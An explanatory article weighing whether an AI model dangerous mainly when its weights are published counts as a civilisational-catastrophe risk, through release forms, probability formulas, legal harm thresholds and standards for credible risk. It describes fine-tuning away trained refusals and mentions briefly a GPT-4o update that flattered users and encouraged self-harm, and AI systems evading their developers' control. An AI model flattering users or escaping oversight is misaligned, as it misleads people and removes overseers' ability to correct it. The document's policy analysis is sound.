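# Does an AI model that is dangerous only when openly released count as a civilisational-catastrophe risk?

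## Open and closed release, and the kind of model in question

A company that has trained an AI model can keep it for its own staff, let customers use it over the internet, or publish it for anyone to download. The choice is largely commercial, but for the most capable models it also affects safety, because many of the measures against misuse work only while the company runs the model itself. A model could therefore be dangerous if published for download even if it is tolerably safe as a service. People who agree on what such a model can do may still disagree about whether it already counts as a risk of civilisational catastrophe, meaning harm large enough to threaten civilisation worldwide.

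### Weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they then determine how it answers a question. The program that runs the model is comparatively easy to write, so anyone who has the weights and the machines to run them can use the model and alter it.

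Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Copying its weights costs almost nothing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running a model of that size is harder than storing it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest downloadable models need so much computing power and expertise that the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

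Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, and developers use fine-tuning to teach models to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. A refusal learned this way is stored in the model's weights, so more training can overwrite it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many people call such models "open source", but developers often publish the weights without the training data and code, so outsiders can use and change the model but could not rebuild it (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The weights are what matter for misuse. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has little means of enforcing it. *Beyond the Binary*, the 2025 paper by Özcan and colleagues, cites the allegation that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit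 ban in the licence.

### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from systems known only to a few employees to systems published with all their data and code. Four forms of access are enough for assessing catastrophic risk.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
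| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Everything, including deleting the model | DeepMind's Gopher, when first announced |
| Vetted users | People or organisations the developer has picked | Filter requests, watch use, cut off a user, withdraw the model | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Public service | Anyone with an account | The same, with far more users to watch | GPT-5 |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone | Nothing about copies already made | DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 |

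The first three rows are all forms of closed access, in which people use the model only through servers that the developer controls and the weights stay private. They differ widely in who can use the model. A public service may have millions of users, some of them hostile, whereas Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, limited Mythos to selected users because of its hacking ability. Zhang still puts the critical boundary just above the last row, because only there does the developer lose all operational control.

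Developers have argued about that boundary since February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* presented GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI said it would not publish the model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. That same month, the digital-rights group EFF warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without evidence to support them. OpenAI then published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. When it released the largest, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although a partner institute had shown that fine-tuning could make the model produce extremist propaganda. The harms under discussion were spam and fake news. Four years later, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation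 Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) considered much larger harms: help with biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They granted that open release had so far done more good than harm in most cases. But they argued that some models likely to appear soon could carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not publish the weights of those models, "at least initially". That wording allowed for publishing such a model later, once society had good enough defences to make it safe.

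### What changes when the weights are public

Safeguards are measures against misuse. Some are built into the model, mainly its trained refusals. Others run on the developer's servers, such as filters on requests and answers, identity checks, and account bans. Publishing the model weakens the built-in safeguards and removes the ones that run on the servers.

Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that earlier fine-tuning trained into a model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them onerous. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, CBS News reported more than 8,000 search results on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for a common label for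 models stripped of their refusals. The count does not show how capable these models are or what people do with them, but it suggests that someone who wants an open-weight model without refusals will often find one already made. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on quite ordinary data can also weaken a model's safety training by accident.

Fine-tuning can add abilities as well as remove refusals. Seger and colleagues judge that strengthening a dangerous ability is harder than removing a filter, because it takes suitable training examples, computing power and technical skill. Still, because fine-tuning can add abilities after release, a developer's tests on the day of release do not establish what the model will be able to do a year later.

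Filters are separate programs, so a person running the model on private hardware can simply leave them out. Identity checks and account bans no longer apply because there are no accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, the company banned and reported accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Each of those steps depended on the company seeing what its users did. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it, so the developer cannot stop the misuse and may never find out that its safeguards failed.

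The developer of an open-weight model also cannot take it back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month, for which no such remedy exists. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a real barrier to casual wrongdoers, but anyone who has kept a copy can still use and share it. A developer can publish a corrected version, but users may not adopt it, and those with the worst intentions have the most reason to ignore it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of a model as spreading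 "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released".

Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can publish a closed model later but can never close an open one. If a developer misjudges a closed model, it can still correct the mistake, despite some embarrassment and whatever harm has happened in the meantime. It can't correct the mistake once the model has been published.

Closed access is still not safe, because users find ways around the safeguards of closed models too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate, though developers have made progress. Refusals differ in degree between open and closed models, since a determined person may get past them in either case. The difference is much sharper for a developer's ability to observe use and recall the model, which the developer either has or does not have.

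### The model in question

A dangerous ability is different from the risk it creates. An ability is what the model can do for someone who gets the most out of it. A model that could guide a moderately trained biologist through the hard steps of making a pathogen has that ability whether its weights are private or published. Tse and colleagues estimate the risk from four things together: the model's abilities, the people who might misuse them, the setting in which the model runs, and society's capacity to withstand the harm. A change of setting can therefore alter the risk a great deal even if the abilities stay the same. Seger and colleagues conclude that good behaviour under closed access is no evidence of good behaviour after publication, which is why developers of open-weight models have begun to test versions with the refusals removed.

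The question concerns a model that could contribute to a civilisational catastrophe if its weights were public, but very probably would not if they stayed private.

Other models are dangerous however they are released. A system could pursue its own aims against its operators, who could not stop it. Such loss of control could begin inside the developer, before anyone outside had used the system. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks from open-weight models because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives a different case in *Our position on open-weights models*. His primary concern is an authoritarian government that builds the most powerful models and uses them for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Such a government might well prefer to keep the weights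 private, but Amodei writes that whether it publishes them is "irrelevant".

Most models are not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, however they are released. GPT-2 turned out to be one of them. Critics have accused Amodei of disparaging open-weight models to protect his business, but he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

The same model might pose a biological risk that depends on open release, because the worry is that many people could misuse it, and a loss-of-control risk that doesn't depend on who can download it. Saying that a model "is dangerous only when openly released" therefore either describes one particular route to harm or implies that every other route is negligible.

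### The chance of catastrophe as a formula

A line of elementary probability makes the structure plain. Fix a period, say ten years. Let *q* be the chance that the model's weights become public in that time, *a* the chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe if they do, and *b* the chance that it does so if they do not. The overall chance *P* is then

*P* = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·*b*

The first term covers futures in which the weights become public, and the second covers those in which they stay private. For a model with a release-dependent risk, *a* is much larger than *b*. For a model that is dangerous under any form of release, both are large, and for a harmless model, both are tiny. In both cases, *q* hardly matters.

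Some invented numbers show how much the chance of the weights becoming public matters in the remaining case. Let *a* be 1% and *b* be 0.01%, so that publication makes catastrophe a hundred times more likely. If the chance of publication is 5%, the first term is 0.05% and the second is 0.0095%, so *P* is about 0.06%. If the chance is 90%, the terms are 0.9% and 0.001%, so *P* is about 0.9%. The same model's overall risk is about fifteen times higher in the second calculation.

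With these numbers, if a developer is 95% sure of keeping its weights private (*q* = 5%), more than four fifths of its total risk still comes from the futures in which they get out. The two terms are equal when *q* is about 1%.

The value of *q* depends only partly on the developer's intentions. A company may change its policy, or someone may leak or steal the weights. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but according to Solaiman they leaked 12 days after the service opened. Meta at first gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers it had approved case by case, but according to Seger and colleagues they were on the public internet within a week. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights or was about to publish them, so these leaks are weak evidence about companies that guard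 their weights closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it cites research that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

*q* also rises with time. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) treats each way a withheld ability can reach other people as a separate channel with a constant yearly rate, and adds the rates. The same method works for the ways a model's weights could get out. If leaks had a rate of 1% a year and theft followed by publication a rate of 2% (invented figures again), the chance of at least one happening within five years would be 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14%.

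Commey's channels are broader than *q*, though. They include distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the answers of the first, and the release of a comparable model by a competitor. Distillation can spread an ability while the original weights remain private, so its dangers belong to *b* in the formula. The dangers of a stolen copy that a government or criminal group keeps for itself also belong to *b*, although this case is neither public release nor closed access in the intended sense. If such theft is likely, *b* may not be low. A competitor's release reduces the marginal risk of publishing this model's weights, meaning the risk that publication adds to what people can already do with existing tools and models, but it doesn't change what this model can do or who holds its weights. Such a release is plausible, since leading open-weight models trail the closed ones by less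 than a year on prominent benchmarks.

The question "does it count?" has at least three meanings. It may be about *a*, the probability of catastrophe if the weights become public, which is 1% for the invented model. It may be about *P*, with an estimate of *q* that allows for leaks, theft and changes of mind; if *q* is 5%, *P* is 0.06%. Or it may be about *P* assuming the developer follows its present plan. If that plan is to keep the weights private, and it succeeds, *P* equals *b*, or 0.01%.

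So two people can accept every number and still give opposite answers, because one is talking about a danger a hundred times as large as the other's. This gap closes when the developer intends to publish. Moonshot, for example, planned to release Kimi K3 as a public download, so *q* was 100% and all three meanings gave the same figure. For a company that keeps its weights private, the third figure depends on the company's plan. The board can reverse that plan in an afternoon, and the chance of catastrophe then moves from *b* to *a* without any change in the model.

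## What counts as a civilisational catastrophe, and when a risk of one is credible

The hypothetical model in the formula has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe if its weights become public. To use that figure, people need to know how much harm counts as a catastrophe and whether the 1% estimate is well enough supported to act on. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have all set thresholds for harm, but the highest, measured in deaths, is about sixteen million times the lowest. Few have stated what makes a risk credible.

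### How much harm

California enacted SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs a downloaded model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

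The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The legislature then passed the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced that text with California's definition and its threshold of more than 50.

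The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk without a casualty figure. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, names four kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy the Code, covers the same four.

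OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy by which the company decides what safeguards a model needs, sets a second, higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

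Researchers who study disasters of every kind set much higher thresholds. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković left the exact boundary open, but they counted an event with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage as a global catastrophe, and not one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise in which specialists and people with strong forecasting records tried to change one another's minds, defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, which is about 800 million people today.

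| Definition | Harm that counts | Activities it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Developing, storing, using or deploying a model |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | No figure; significant impact on the EU market, with harm that can spread at scale | Developing a model, placing it on the market, or using it |
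| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Deploying a model; for the most dangerous abilities, developing one |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion qualifies; 10,000 deaths or $10 billion does not | None in particular |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | At least 10% of humanity dead within five years | None in particular |

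A chemical attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under Californian law, but it would not threaten civilisation. The casualty threshold in the two state laws is 200,000 times lower than the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković had in mind, and OpenAI's threshold is thousands of times lower. A civilisational catastrophe would exceed all these thresholds, so the laws cover the risk of one. But they also cover models that pose no such risk, and a company that reports a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 may mean an event confined to a single building.

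Even ten million deaths may be too low a threshold. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, and civilisation kept working. The tournament's 10% fits the word "civilisational" better, though it is still a round number that someone chose. Two long-standing critics of environmental alarm argue in Breakthrough Journal that setting the threshold at human extinction would be a mistake. They discuss a 2025 study by the research institute RAND, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of people, which would be unthinkable whether or not anyone survived. In the examples that follow, a civilisational catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity.

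### Storing a model, deploying it and publishing it

None of the definitions singles out the publication of weights. SB 53 comes closest, because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone else "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers both publishing weights and selling access through a website. A developer owes the same documents in either case, even though it can withdraw website access but not published weights.

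The word "storage" matters more for a model that is dangerous only when its weights are public, because a model that sits unreleased on a company's servers can pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense if it is foreseeable that thieves will take it and use it to kill people. Both state laws accordingly require the largest developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights and to report regularly on the risks of using models internally. But developers must report a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only once it results in death or bodily injury. When a model is dangerous mainly if its weights get out, the authorities would want to hear about the theft well before anyone is hurt.

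In the EU, developers must assess systemic risks that stem from developing a model, placing it on the market or using it. The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, "High" and the higher "Critical". When a model reaches High, the company must protect its weights during development and have safeguards against misuse before deploying it to outsiders. When a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards during development, whatever it plans to do with the model.

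The definitions also differ in what they compare a model with. SB 53 excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore discount information found in textbooks, but not information just because a rival's chatbot would also reveal it. OpenAI similarly measures biological help against the tools available in 2021. Both baselines exclude today's AI models, which makes a model's marginal risk look larger than a comparison with other current models would.

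### Developers' thresholds describe abilities

Companies usually decide what to do with a model by using capability thresholds, rather than by estimating how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. These thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's own policies require stronger measures. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what they could find for themselves. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or if it can complete the whole process with suitable equipment and no human help. OpenAI associates High with more frequent attacks of familiar kinds. It mentions "millions of deaths" only at Critical, and that is roughly the scale at which Bostrom and Ćirković place a global catastrophe.

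Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its CB-1 threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not shown that the model could give novices significant help, but it said it could not rule this out and added stricter protections as a precaution. By September 2026, it had found that Claude Opus 5.5 reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

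Reaching CB-1 means that Opus 5.5 could significantly help certain people. It does not establish how many of those people want to kill on a large scale, how many would succeed with help, or how far the harm would spread. If almost nobody tried, the chance of catastrophe would stay small even after a model crossed CB-1. A model that stopped just short of CB-2 could still add more risk than a stronger model if far more people could use it. The thresholds are best understood as warning levels that a developer sets where it expects the risk to start rising.

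This kind of threshold also doesn't change with how a model is released. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had published the weights instead, the rating would have been the same, but the danger would have been much greater.

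OpenAI considers the form of release after a model has reached a capability threshold. It then assesses how likely severe harm is in the planned deployment, with safeguards in place. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the company says it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the published framework doesn't state what probability would be too high.

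In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung thought it more principled to set a limit on risk than on a model's abilities, but doubted that anyone could yet estimate the risk reliably. They recommended that companies first choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to decide which abilities count as dangerous, and then base their decisions mostly on those abilities. Companies have largely adopted the last step without publishing the level of risk they consider acceptable.

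### Four standards for a credible risk

The most cautious standard treats a risk as credible until someone has ruled it out. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It did this with its model Astra in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), preliminary test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic reasoned the same way about Opus 4. In both cases the company could not rule out a dangerous ability, which is still several steps away from a catastrophe.

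The rule-out standard treats a one-in-ten chance the same as a one-in-ten-million chance if neither has been ruled out. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a demanding version, in which a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of use and its developers must supply safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The standard's weakness is that nobody can rule out anything completely. A company that claims to have ruled out a danger means that the chance is too small to matter, so it has used a probability threshold without stating it.

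In 1942, people working on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others ruled this out by calculating that the reaction would lose energy faster than it could produce it. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* uses the episode to argue that people who warn of an AI catastrophe owe the public strong evidence. But the people who did the calculation were the ones building the bomb, and they did it before they tested it. The episode therefore supports careful analysis but is a poor argument for putting the burden on those who raise the alarm. Physics could also settle the 1942 question, while there is no equivalent calculation for how many people would misuse a downloaded model.

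A more sceptical standard puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the danger exists. They must describe each step from the model to the disaster and show that each is feasible. One of OpenAI's tests for deciding which dangers to track is a weaker version of this, requiring only that it be possible to identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm". The Breakthrough Journal article also argues that analysts should examine the actual routes to disaster, and predicts that most will resemble older risks with familiar remedies.

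The pathway standard treats small chances unevenly. It counts a risk if every step is feasible, even if the steps are very unlikely to occur together, but excludes a risk if one step has not been shown to be feasible. That evidence may be missing only because nobody could responsibly test the step. For example, no laboratory would let untrained volunteers try to start a pandemic.

People could instead set a probability and act on any risk above it. Legislators have described such a threshold in words but have never given a number. An earlier RAISE bill required that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the version New York first enacted barred developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical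 harm". Both states now use California's standard, "foreseeable and material". It is easier to satisfy than "probable", because a 1% chance of mass death is not probable but may well be foreseeable and material. None of these phrases settles whether a chance of one in a thousand is enough, so a court would have to decide.

Other industries do set numerical limits. American aviation rules accept a failure that would destroy an airliner only if it is extremely improbable, which engineers conventionally take to mean a chance of less than one in a billion per hour of flight. The British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at an industrial site is intolerable if its chance exceeds one in 5,000 a year. California uses almost the same casualty figure but doesn't specify a frequency. Operators and manufacturers in these industries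 have to show that the risk is below the limit. They can do so because engineers can count past accidents and test components until they fail, but AI developers have nothing comparable for catastrophes.

The British limit, designed for 50 deaths, is also much too loose for 800 million. If the tolerable chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be sixteen million times lower, or about one in 80 billion a year, and no one could show that an AI model met that limit.

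That proportional rule is in effect the last of the four standards, expected deaths, which multiplies the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million both come to ten expected deaths. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has made an estimate of this kind for open-weight models. Expected deaths is the only one of the four standards under which the size of a disaster can fully make up for its improbability, so almost any risk of civilisational catastrophe qualifies. Homeland Security News Wire complains that once extinction enters the calculation, nearly any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable. In practice the burden of proof returns to the developer, who has to show that an already tiny probability is even smaller.

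The model from the formula shows how much the four can differ. Its weights are private, with a 5% chance of getting out within ten years, so its overall chance of contributing to a catastrophe is about 0.06%. In this example, the catastrophe would kill 800 million people. The developer's tests could not rule out the dangerous ability. Specialists can trace every step to the catastrophe except one, which nobody has shown a small group could carry out. A regulator acts on any chance above 0.1% in ten years, or on any risk with more than 1,000 expected deaths.

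On these assumptions, the risk is credible under the rule-out standard, because the tests did not rule out the ability. It is not credible under the pathway standard, because a step in the pathway is missing, or under the probability standard, because the probability of 0.06% is below the 0.1% threshold. Under the expected-deaths standard it is credible by a wide margin, with about 476,000 expected deaths.

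If the developer publishes the weights, the chance of catastrophe rises from 0.06% to 1%, and the risk becomes credible under the probability standard as well. It would meet that standard once the chance of the weights getting out reached about 9%. Under the other three standards the answer stays the same. The pathway still lacks a step after publication. Expected deaths would exceed the limit even if the weights were certain to stay private, because 0.01% of 800 million is 80,000. Under a strict rule-out standard, the developer of a closed model would have to rule out theft as well as misuse, which no company can do.

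With these numbers, the form of release changes the answer only for someone who uses a probability line. This result depends partly on where the lines are. If the regulator tolerated a million expected deaths, publication would also change the answer under the expected-deaths standard. The result still explains why people who argue about open weights often seem to disagree about facts when they have chosen different standards. Someone who insists on ruling the danger out will regard even a closed model as a catastrophic risk, while someone who wants a complete pathway may not regard even a published one as such a risk.

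### The objection to numbers

Both the probability standard and the expected-deaths standard need an estimate, and many people doubt that anyone can make one. The writers in Breakthrough Journal are sceptical of what insiders call P(doom), the probability that AI brings about disaster. They object to claims about catastrophe that seem precise and empirical but rest on assumptions nobody has examined. They still think criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI, and they consider misuse a far more obvious risk than machines with aims of their own.

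Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* why the precision misleads. People are used to probabilities that come from a method with a track record, such as a weather model, so they trust a number more than a vague warning. A probability of human extinction has no such method behind it and may be no more than a guess. Their objection is to forecasts of extinction from AI, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a project that surveys experts on the future of AI. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a forecaster's number is not a reason.

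The spread of published estimates supports them. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses a 2022 survey in which experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. In a later survey, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human power at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill most of humanity by 2200. The tournament's superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a 2.1% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity this century. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper's readers to remember that predictions are guesses. She suspects that the superforecasters are nearer the truth,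 but takes the disagreement as a sign that everyone is "clueless".

Even if these figures agreed, they could not settle the question about open release. They concern AI as a whole, often over most of a century, while the formula requires *a* and *b* for one particular model, and nobody can work out either value from a survey about catastrophe.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone writes one down. Suppose a developer expects that publishing its model will save 1,000 lives over ten years through better medicine, and that the only possible harm is a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. If the developer cares only about the number of lives, publishing makes sense only if the added chance of catastrophe is below one in 800,000. A developer that publishes on those grounds has acted as though it believed the chance was that low,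 even if it would call any such estimate meaningless. The pathway and rule-out standards also involve implicit judgments of probability, since someone has to decide when a step is feasible enough or a danger remote enough.

Such a number measures confidence and need not come from counting past events. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares P(doom) with a person's 50% belief that a meeting will waste their time. The theory behind such numbers requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. The person can then multiply the probability of each outcome by its value and compare the results. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international politics, likewise accepts percentages for unprecedented dangers, so long as everyone understands that they are not like lottery odds.

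The reply is correct, but it establishes less than it seems to. A decision implies only a limit on how likely someone believes the disaster is, not an estimate of the danger, and only if that person weighs outcomes by their average. Someone who refuses to take any avoidable chance of disaster has committed to no probability at all. And because the theory requires only consistency, two people can hold estimates a thousand times apart without either making a mistake in reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons therefore still applies to governments. It applies equally to a government that does nothing, since leaving developers free to publish anything also exposes people to a risk they have not accepted.

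How exact a risk estimate must be depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator acts on any risk above 0.1%. If honest estimates for a published model run from 0.5% to 20%, they all exceed that threshold, so the regulator doesn't need to know which is correct. If they run from 0.001% to 1%, they don't settle whether to act, and the regulator has to decide on other grounds, such as whether the danger can be ruled out or whether publication could wait. Objections to false precision are therefore strongest when estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, which is likely to be common for a new model.

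It may be possible to test forecasters of AI catastrophe before a catastrophe happens. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for testing the accuracy of expert predictions, in which AI forecasting programs estimate the chance of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The bottom of that range is close to the harm thresholds in American state law, and the top is the tournament's threshold for catastrophe. The programs put the chance of a loss at the top of the range at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The smaller losses are common enough that people may be able to check the forecasts against events, and a program that was badly wrong about a thousand deaths would deserve little trust about 800 million. A good record would be weaker evidence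 than a bad one, because killing a tenth of humanity may require a different weapon, such as one that spreads by itself, and success at predicting ordinary attacks would reveal little about that.

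## The view that the form of release decides

In the worked example, a regulator who acts on any chance of catastrophe above 0.1% in ten years would leave the model alone while its developer guarded the weights, and would step in once the developer decided to publish them. Some researchers and developers think this is the right result and have built their release rules around it. In their view, the level of risk can only be judged for a model together with its form of release, so a closed model with working safeguards can stay below a threshold that the same model would cross if anyone could download it.

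Regulators treat other dangerous things in much the same way. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies used as a poison gas in 1915. A tank of chlorine endangers a town if it is large, badly maintained, easy to break into and close to houses. Safety inspectors can learn little about that danger from the chemistry alone, so they assess the whole plant and its surroundings.

The invented figures from the formula, 1% for a published model and 0.01% for a private one, show how this works for AI. Suppose that over ten years 1,000 people would try to use the model to kill on a huge scale, and that each person who gets its full help has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the weights are public, all 1,000 get that help, and the chance of catastrophe is about 1%. If the same model's weights are private and the developer's safeguards stop 99% of the attempts,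 ten people get the help, and the chance is about 0.01%. The 99% includes people who never try because the account is in their own name, as well as attempts stopped by the model refusing, a filter catching the answer, or the company banning the account in time.

The same arithmetic shows how capable a model can be before it becomes too dangerous. To stay within the regulator's 0.1%, a closed model that helps ten attackers could give each a chance of success of up to one in 10,000, while an open model that helps all 1,000 could give each no more than one in a million. With these numbers, the limit for the open model is a hundred times stricter, so a developer could keep offering a model as a service long after it had become too dangerous to publish.

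If regulators ignored the form of release and judged every model by what the most malicious user could do with unrestricted access, they would shut down well-guarded services that hospitals and software companies find useful. Developers would also have less reason to pay for filters and identity checks, since these would not affect the judgement. Judging every model by how it behaves as a service would instead let developers publish weights that should stay private.

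### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues worked out this view in detail in their November 2026 framework for open-weight models. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops the GLM models and publishes weights. The framework is stricter with open models than with closed ones, even though Z.AI has a commercial interest in rules that permit open release.

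The framework covers only open-weight models that come close to the most capable models in some dangerous area. It takes its basic limits from a companion document by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In that document, a red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a developer should strengthen its precautions. Tse and colleagues then use four dimensions to judge how much margin an open-weight model needs.

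A model's **deployment environment** is the setting in which it runs, including the rules that apply and the people who supervise it. A company that runs its own model can impose the same limits on every customer, although it sees little of what customers do with the answers. Once the weights are public, the same model may run in a hospital, in a bank or on a private machine with no supervision.

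A **threat source** is anything that could set off the harm, such as a malicious user, a careless operator or a fault in the model. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might use an open model into four groups. Ordinary users take the tools they find, skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams can retrain and re-engineer it, and well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the original developer's. A closed service can exclude some of these people, but publishing the model gives them all access at once. If a professional team then removes the model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users with enough computing power can download and run it, even if they couldn't have removed the safeguards themselves.

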